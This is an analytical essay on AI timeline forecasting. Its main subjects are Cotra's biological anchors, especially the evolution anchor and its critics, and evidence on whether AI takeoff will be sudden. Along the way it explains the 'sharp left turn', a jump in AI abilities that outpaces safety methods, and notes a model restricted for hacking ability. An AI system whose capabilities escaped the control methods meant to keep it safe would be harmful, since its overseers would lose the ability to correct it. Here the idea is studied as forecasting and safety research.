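An engineer can't infer from the odds of an evolutionary step how much work it would take to get the same result, so some forecasters estimate that work directly, as computation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Moravec counted the operations needed to run a brain, but not those needed to produce one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. She based one of her estimates on the computation done by animal brains over their whole evolutionary history.

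### Cotra's anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and when somebody could afford it. She based the first estimate on six "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might be similar to the amount of computation required.

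The lifetime anchor is the smallest. If a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra's central estimate for training a machine on this basis was much higher, about 10^28 FLOP, which allows for machines learning far less efficiently than children. Three other anchors assume a model about as large as a brain and differ in how long it must act before it gets feedback, from seconds to years. Their central estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and CeSIA puts their combined weight in the forecast at 65%. The genome anchor, at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

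The evolution anchor is the largest, at 10^41 FLOP, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the anchor is based on the expectation that human designs and training methods will be at least as efficient as natural selection. Developers should then need no more computation than evolution did.

### The multiplication

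Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at one time, N, by the operations each performs per second, r, and by the number of seconds, t:

N × r × t = 10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to about the time when animals separated from other eukaryotes, some 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. The other two factors come from nematodes, tiny worms with very simple nervous systems. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, which gives a total of about 10^25 FLOP per second. She also multiplied 7 billion people by 10^15 FLOP per second and got 7 × 10^24, so all human brains together do nearly as much computation as all nematodes. But there were far fewer people for most of the past, so she treated the typical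 animal as something like a nematode.

| Change to the calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| Lowest nematode population, 10^20 | 10^40 |
| Highest nematode population, 10^22 | 10^42 |
| 100 times as many operations per animal | 10^43 |
| 600 million years without rounding | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| 3.5 billion years, with 10^25 FLOP per second throughout | 1.1 × 10^42 |

The length of time affects the estimate least, because the whole history of life is only about six times as long as the history of nervous systems. The number of animals and the number of operations in each can change the estimate much more.

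The estimate also depends on which animals one chooses to count. Cotra called her typical animal the "average ancestor", but people do not descend from nematodes. If only the human line counted, the total could be much smaller. With invented figures of a trillion ancestors alive at a time, each performing a billion FLOP per second, the total would be 10^37 FLOP. The argument for counting other animals is that our ancestors evolved among them, as their predators, prey and competitors. But that makes nematodes part of the environment, and it is unclear why their brain activity should measure how much they contributed to the evolution of our brains.

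### Why the eukaryotic cell costs nothing

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out more than 80% of the history of life, including the origin of the eukaryotic cell. According to Kay and colleagues' molecular clock, the last common ancestor of eukaryotes lived about a billion years before the period Cotra counts.

Leaving this period out makes sense if AI developers, who already have chips and electricity, don't have to reproduce what evolution achieved in it. It also assumes that the activity of neurons was the only computation evolution performed.

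The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Martin puts the number of prokaryotic cells that have ever lived at roughly 10^40. If each cell counted as one operation, they would add only a tenth to Cotra's total. But a bacterium copies a few million DNA letters when it divides, and if copying each letter counted as one operation, prokaryotes alone would account for more than 10^46 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much as all the animal brains in her estimate. None of these figures, including the zero in Cotra's calculation, measures how hard it was to evolve a eukaryotic cell, so her estimate can't support a claim that the eukaryotic step was easy.

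Cotra's total also does not account for the observation selection effect, which the researcher Ege Erdil estimates could raise the total by up to a factor of a million.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Brains evolved in bodies that had to find food and avoid predators, so anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate the surroundings as well as the brains. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP leaves this out. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation needed for two examples he had mentioned. Running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both figures are negligible next to Cotra's total, but each covers only one simulation, and 10^21 animals would need surroundings at the same time.

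Whether the objection matters depends on how detailed an environment each animal needs. Simulating the environment at 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second would raise the total by only 40%. That would provide about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, enough to run a copy of *Minecraft* in each square, but only 4,000 FLOP per second for each nematode. If every nematode needed 10^11 FLOP per second to simulate its environment, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

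Cotra considered this problem in her report and expected running the model to take most of the computation in AI training, because supplying text takes almost none and game-playing programs already use about as much computation as the games themselves. This is a good reply for systems that learn from text, but it is less convincing for the evolution anchor. The anchor is appealing because it is based on repeating a process that is known to have worked, and that process took place in a physical world.

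At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. He multiplied 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings, and by 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one FLOP is far too little to simulate an atom for a second. On the other hand, most of the atoms in a human body probably didn't affect the evolution of intelligence.

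Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the resources evolution used from those people would need to imitate it on a computer. The second could be much larger, since simulating a physical process can require more energy than the process itself. They also tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. They concluded that such an estimate would depend on speculation about what could have worked, which would defeat the anchor's purpose of relying on what did work.

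### Estimating the total from energy

Erdil proposed a way to estimate evolution's computation without counting animals. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of outer space, E is about 3 × 10^−23 joules, so a year of sunlight could power about 10^47 erasures.

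Erdil then reduced this number to allow for real conditions. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than the temperature used in that calculation, each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, and physical systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the limit. Most sunlight also plays no part in evolution, so he divided by another 100 to 1,000. He arrived at about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Using the lowest or highest value for every adjustment gives a range of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP for the billion years.

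Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of living things. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, and 2 × 10^40 using the energy consumption of the whole body. Both are close to Cotra's 10^41. They consider these figures conservative upper limits, because the average organism probably processes information less efficiently than a person does. The agreement somewhat supports her estimate of how much neural computation took place, but it doesn't establish how much computation simulating the environment would take or whether neural computation is the right thing to count.

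There is no agreement on how much two other criticisms should change the estimate. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argued that evolution searched through a much larger range of designs than AI researchers had in 2020, including brains whose wiring changes during life. If that search was necessary, 10^41 FLOP used on 2020 designs might not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in the other direction that evolutionary search is inefficient compared with the methods developers use, and he cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

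### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that AI developers use computation so differently from evolution that evolution's total is irrelevant. As an analogy, he noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

He also thought that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, extrapolating from the best current methods is like assuming that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have matched GPT-3 with enough computation. On this view, the first AGI will probably work in a way that makes earlier estimates of its requirements meaningless. Other researchers, including Carl Shulman, replied that hardware drives progress more than software does, and that people find good algorithms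 fairly soon after they have the computation to use them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's report sets bounds on when AI might arrive and does not describe how people will build it. He agrees in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method has most of the weaknesses critics have found. But he argues that if an expensive route to transformative AI would work, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one by the time anybody can afford it. A new kind of algorithm would make the date earlier, which is consistent with an upper bound.

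He also had an answer to the 20-watt example. He would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use approached the brain's and there were no better measure. He thought computation was a better measure, because AI had improved as developers used more of it.

Yudkowsky's best response is that an amount of computation is an upper bound only if somebody knows a method that would produce AGI with that amount. He doubted that the methods of 2020 would do so, and expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond its existing level. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given decades of further work. Evolution can't settle this disagreement, because the success of its search doesn't show developers how to turn 10^41 FLOP into a mind.

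Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of 100,000-fold, which would bring it down to 10^36 FLOP. Together with cheaper chips and higher spending, this implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, even for someone who relied only on the evolution anchor. The estimate therefore challenged the view that such systems were centuries away, but it was of little use to Yudkowsky, who already expected them sooner than Cotra did.

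### The largest training runs of 2026

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of the computation used to train AI models. According to Our World in Data, its highest estimate as of December 2026 is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and expects 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031.

| Quantity | FLOP | Relative to GPT-6 Astra |
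|---|---|---|
| One human brain over 32 years | 10^24 | about 1/940 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor with the methods of 2020 | 10^28 | 11 times |
| Nesov's projection for 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 230 times |
| Evolution anchor after all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed | 10^36 | 1 billion times |
| Evolution anchor with the methods of 2020 | 10^41 | 100 trillion times |

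These figures are uncertain, but not by enough to close the gap. About half the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that Epoch AI's most speculative estimates could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. Even if GPT-6 Astra had used 31 times as much computation as estimated, the evolution anchor would still be more than a trillion times larger.

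The two totals also cover different things. Cotra's includes every animal that died without offspring, whereas a published training figure covers only the final run of one model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* makes this distinction for GPT-5, which probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A fairer comparison would add the failed experiments and the earlier models that developers learned from. If these multiplied the training figure by 1,000, Cotra's total would still be 100 billion times larger.

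Since 2010, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 22 years, in the late 2040s. But Nesov's projections imply that growth will slow to about 2.2-fold a year between 2028 and 2031, and he expects developers to run short of fresh training data. At the slower rate, the largest runs would not reach 10^41 FLOP until the 2060s.

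### What models can do with that much computation

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, the highest score at the time (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The model also set a record in mathematics but came behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. OpenAI said it had some of the qualities of AGI. *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the test results show many of the usual weaknesses alongside its strengths. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

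These results count against treating the brain's own 10^24 FLOP as a threshold. If the largest runs grew at the average rate, they passed that figure around 2022, and models trained with nearly 1,000 times as much compute still fall short of a competent employee on some kinds of work. Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 has held up better, since nobody is known to have reached it. Nesov projects that developers will pass it by 2028.

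The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP still holds as an upper bound, but it has been a very loose one. Models trained with about a hundred-trillionth of that computation can already do a large share of skilled intellectual work. If AGI arrives at 10^28 or even 10^30 FLOP, the bound will have been correct but at least 100 billion times too high. Only a developer who used 10^41 FLOP sensibly and still failed to build AGI could show that the bound was wrong.

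Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains and culture are products of the evolution in Cotra's calculation. The training figures leave out the computation it took to produce those writers, much as her total leaves out the cell. The gap therefore doesn't mean that all but a hundred-trillionth of evolution's computation was wasted.

### Why the forecast was late, and what Cotra thinks now

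Cotra's forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters, including her. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithms. Relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Including growth in hardware and spending, she expected effective computation to rise about 3.6-fold a year, but it rose 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

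The evolution anchor contributed very little to this mistake. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a middle anchor, based on a brain-sized model that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the forecast. Putting the measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model moves the expected date of AGI to about 2030.

The same evidence partly supports Yudkowsky's criticism. He was right that the 2050s were too late, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) he criticised Open Philanthropy for promoting the forecast. But he had also expected the methods of 2020 to stall soon after GPT-3, and they did not. Astral Codex Ten finds no new paradigm of the kind he predicted, although around 2024 developers started to get large gains by having models reason at length before answering.

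In 2022 Cotra brought her own forecast forward to about 2040. She now works at METR, which measures AI abilities by how long a task would take a human expert. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours and gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research and development without people by then.

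Forecasters who have built on her approach have also moved away from biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model still estimated how much computation an AI system would need to replace human programmers, but based this estimate on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete.

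## Sudden jumps in human evolution and in measured AI progress

Forecasters who use evolution to argue that AI will take off suddenly mostly cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor from only about 6 million years ago, and their brains share most of their parts. Yet humans have spread over the whole planet and walked on the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive only in parts of Africa. The eukaryotic cell is a weaker example, since its origin looks sudden largely because the intermediate forms died out.

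### Humans, chimpanzees and the direction of selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Surprised by Brains* (2008) and *Intelligence Explosion Economics* (2013) that returns on brain improvements did not diminish during human evolution and may have grown. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. That threefold increase, together with whatever rewiring natural selection produced in a few million years, accompanied an enormous increase in power. If AI development has similar returns, a modest improvement could take a system from unimpressive to far more capable than people.

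This argument works only if human power comes mainly from the intelligence of individual brains and selection favoured intelligence both before and after the human line appeared. If selection began to favour intelligence only in the human line, the sudden gain might reflect that change rather than a change in how hard intelligence was to improve. The returns on investment in AI must also resemble the returns on investment in brains. The number of neurons alone can't support the argument, because an African elephant has about 250 billion, more than a human has.

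In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption that evolution was selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. He argued that these abilities did little for an ape's reproductive success, and that they improved quickly once selection turned towards them. A graph of human success looks abrupt if it covers all of evolution, but it might look gradual if it began when selection changed direction. Christiano expects no such change in AI, because developers optimise for usefulness all along.

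This reply explains the human case well, but developers can only train for what they can score. They reward a model for predicting text or passing tests that a program can check, and hope that broader usefulness follows. METR updated its measurements of AI abilities in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at those that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

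Judgment may therefore be like scientific ability before selection favoured it. If somebody found a good way to reward judgment, it could improve quickly, for the reason Christiano gives. But developers already know about this weakness and are working on it, so a long period of neglect is less likely.

Other writers respond to Christiano by pointing to cumulative culture. An animal can learn by its own trial and error or by copying others. With the right mixture of the two, knowledge builds up from one generation to the next, because animals keep making discoveries and others copy them before they are lost.

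A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could create a threshold. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge, plus 0.05 units for every unit it inherited, and passes on a fraction f of what it knows. The stock K then changes as follows:

K_next = fK + 0.05K + 1

If f is below 0.95, the stock settles at 1/(0.95 − f). That is about 2 units when f is 0.5, 20 units when f is 0.9, and 100 units when f is 0.94. At 0.95 or above, the stock never stops growing. A small, smooth improvement in the ability to learn from others can therefore have an abrupt effect, even if selection never changes direction.

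| Argument | What must be true of human evolution | What must be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in brains brought great power, so expect a sudden takeoff | Selection favoured intelligence throughout, and the returns did not diminish | Better AI designs bring similar returns |
| Selection changed direction, so expect a gradual takeoff | Selection neglected the abilities behind technology until late | Developers never neglect an important ability |
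| Culture crossed a threshold, so expect a sudden takeoff | Knowledge began to accumulate once people could copy each other well enough | A comparable threshold still lies ahead |

The cultural argument makes a doubtful assumption about AI. Language models learn from an enormous written record at the start of training, so they begin with most of what human culture took thousands of generations to accumulate. Anyone who expects a second threshold has to explain what models lose now but would later begin to accumulate.

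### The sharp left turn

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities that outpaces the methods meant to keep it safe. Supporters of the idea often appeal to evolution. Natural selection is slow, but it produced human brains, which learn far faster than genes change, and human abilities then grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. By analogy, gradient descent might produce something inside a model that improves much faster than gradient descent could improve it.

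Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals pass on only their genes, so what an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass on what they learned as well, through culture.

Pope estimates how much learning had been going to waste. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and considers this conservative because brains probably learn more from each update.

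To reproduce these conditions, an AI developer would have to run billions of steps of learning inside a model for every step of the outer search, and then delete what the model had learned. Nobody would spend computation that way. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, after tuning the method on small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

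Developers often discard earlier training in a similar way by training a new model from scratch, but this wastes relatively little computation because the newest model usually takes far more than its predecessors. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all that work would help a little, but it could not speed up progress 100,000-fold.

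Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, by two routes unrelated to the human case. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather their own training data, for instance by running biological experiments faster than human scientists. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it.

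His account assumes that the abilities of individual human ancestors rose smoothly. Nobody can check this, because fossils preserve the size of a skull but don't show how well its owner could reason.

The best reply is that culture explains how knowledge accumulated but not why humans could use it. A chimpanzee raised among people is surrounded by human culture but never learns algebra. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) develops this reply, though it doesn't address Pope directly. It argues that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that the design of the human brain must fit in a fairly small genome. Humans then invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any further redesign of the brain. The essay concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

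The author expects the takeoff after that discovery to be extremely sharp, even if AI never improves itself. Getting from the first impressive results to an AI that surpasses people in almost every field might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts from language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Training a system with human-level abilities might need about as much hardware as one gaming computer.

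The human brain proves that some algorithm can do what people do, but developers may find that algorithm gradually, and the half-finished versions may be useful. The author concedes that technologies with large potential profits seldom make sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. The essay gives the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the help of internal Claude models, so language models can at least help find such solutions.

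The timing of human history also supports Pope's view. People with brains much like ours had existed for perhaps 300,000 years before any of them farmed, about 12,000 years ago. This delay would be hard to explain if a new brain design had been enough, but we would expect it if progress depended on culture, which accumulates slowly at first.

Pope's reasoning can also be used to argue against his conclusion. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so much of what it works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it, just as what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A reliable way to keep and combine what millions of copies learn while working could speed up progress considerably. But developers pay for the computation that models use at work as well as in training, so it is hard to see where they could have overlooked a factor of 100,000.

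### Smooth improvement and abrupt success

Researchers can measure whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. The question became prominent in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, while the largest version did well.

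Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They pointed out that most of the reported jumps came from tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement was much smoother. They also chose scoring methods harsh enough to make ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

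The mechanism is simple. If a task needs n steps in a row to succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

| Success on each step | Average number of errors in 50 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 92% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 3 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
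| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 94% adds only 4 percentage points to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 24. From 90% to 99%, the rate on each step rises by a tenth, while the rate on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold.

The same model shows why two graphs of one system can look so different. The number of steps at which an AI succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 7 steps when p is 90% and 69 steps when p is 99%. Newsroom America reports that METR's original graph showed the length of tasks AI models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, growing from 7 steps to 69 would take a little over a year. METR's graph would show steady growth during that time, but a company that needed the 50-step task would see AI go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often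 than not.

"Mirage" is a misleading word for some of these jumps, because although a strict score can hide earlier progress, it often measures the result people want. A proof with one false step in 50 does not establish its conclusion, and a program written to break into a computer must get past every defence.

The model oversimplifies by assuming that a mistake ruins the task, whereas people and AI systems can often notice and correct their mistakes. If an AI system that fails on 10% of steps learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its failure rate per step falls to 1%, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%. If the system learned this skill quickly, the jump would not be a product of the scoring.

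There are also thresholds that Schaeffer's criticism does not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, the measure of error in predicting text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with scores that gave partial credit.

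Most researchers now accept that the choice of score can create or hide a jump, but predicting abilities remains difficult. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A smooth trend in loss offers limited reassurance to a forecaster who can't tell what the next model will be able to do.

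### How far prediction loss tracks capability

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), so it falls as the model predicts better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the main limitation of loss is that it measures only what a model learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and so on. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

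Some of Anthropic's published figures show how much can change while the loss stays the same. The table gives them as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. The index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
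| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Scores likewise rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Pretraining evidently matters too, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, though it still scores well below o3.

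These results also make the debate about emergence look dated, because it was mostly about what happens as models get larger. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. A curve relating ability only to size or loss would not have shown that progress.

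In 2026 the loss itself began to fall faster. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

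Small changes in loss can greatly change the probability of a long output. A model with a loss of L gives a typical passage of 50 fragments a probability of about e^(−50L). A fall of 0.022 in L makes that exact passage about 3 times as probable, and a fall of 0.156 makes it about 2,400 times as probable. The calculation shows why such a bend attracted attention, although reproducing a passage word for word is not the same as solving a problem.

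The bend could be partly a measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the code sample was small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives estimates of the acceleration from four to ten times, depending on how one draws the lines. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

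If the bend is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, around the time of the bend, the company finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements and use larger computers that were already available. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

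If gw is right, OpenAI went through a much smaller version of what Pope describes in human evolution, in which potential progress built up behind an obstacle and was realized quickly once the obstacle was gone. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, compared with a factor of 100,000 for culture. Such backlogs can form in AI development, but competitors limit their size by overtaking a company that is stuck.

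The abrupt change in loss did not produce an equally abrupt change in ability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change in trend at the same point. METR's researchers offer a possible explanation in a preliminary note. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem, and that this skill can improve while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have relied more on this skill in some years and more on pretraining in others, while their overall ability rose fairly steadily. If this is right, a steady overall trend can hide large shifts in the sources of progress.

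### Breaking into software and proving theorems

Averages over many tests can also hide a jump in one field. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. One way to measure such a jump is by how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend.

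If that estimate is right, anyone who had planned around the earlier trend had seven months less to fix their software than they expected. Even so, a seven-month jump does little to support a comparison with chimpanzees and humans, because a leap like the human one would put a model many years ahead of trend in most fields at once.

Mathematics provides the best evidence for sudden change. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the recent wave of AI solutions to open problems unprecedented in the history of science. By its count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year.

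Much of the burst came from ordinary use of a single system. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had put to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check, and OpenAI withdrew three others within days. Only 21% were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation, so OpenAI had not simply spent vast sums on a few famous problems.

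A burst this large is abrupt for any science, but it doesn't show that mathematical ability itself jumped. A list of famous open problems contains only those that the best mathematicians have failed to solve, so a steadily improving system will score zero until it surpasses them, then begin to solve many. The improvement was already visible on easier tests. As djbinder recalls, people mocked leading models a few years ago for being unable to multiply reliably. By the middle of 2025, AI systems were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

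The many-step model applies here as well, since a long proof fails if one step does. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can often check the answer. The burst was still sudden for mathematicians. A forecaster would have had some warning from the easier tests, but almost none from the number of famous problems solved each year. The threshold claim can be true of what AI achieves in a particular field even if the underlying ability improves smoothly.

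### A steeper trend and its cause

Christiano proposed calling AI takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither doubling has happened, so for now the evidence has to come from tests of AI systems.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has one of the most regular trends. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the lengths themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time as well as the lengths.

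Task length has grown exponentially, but its steady doubling time means there has been no leap. The slope of general capability indices, however, has changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The rate was roughly constant before and after. OpenAI's models accounted for this change, while Anthropic's kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled.

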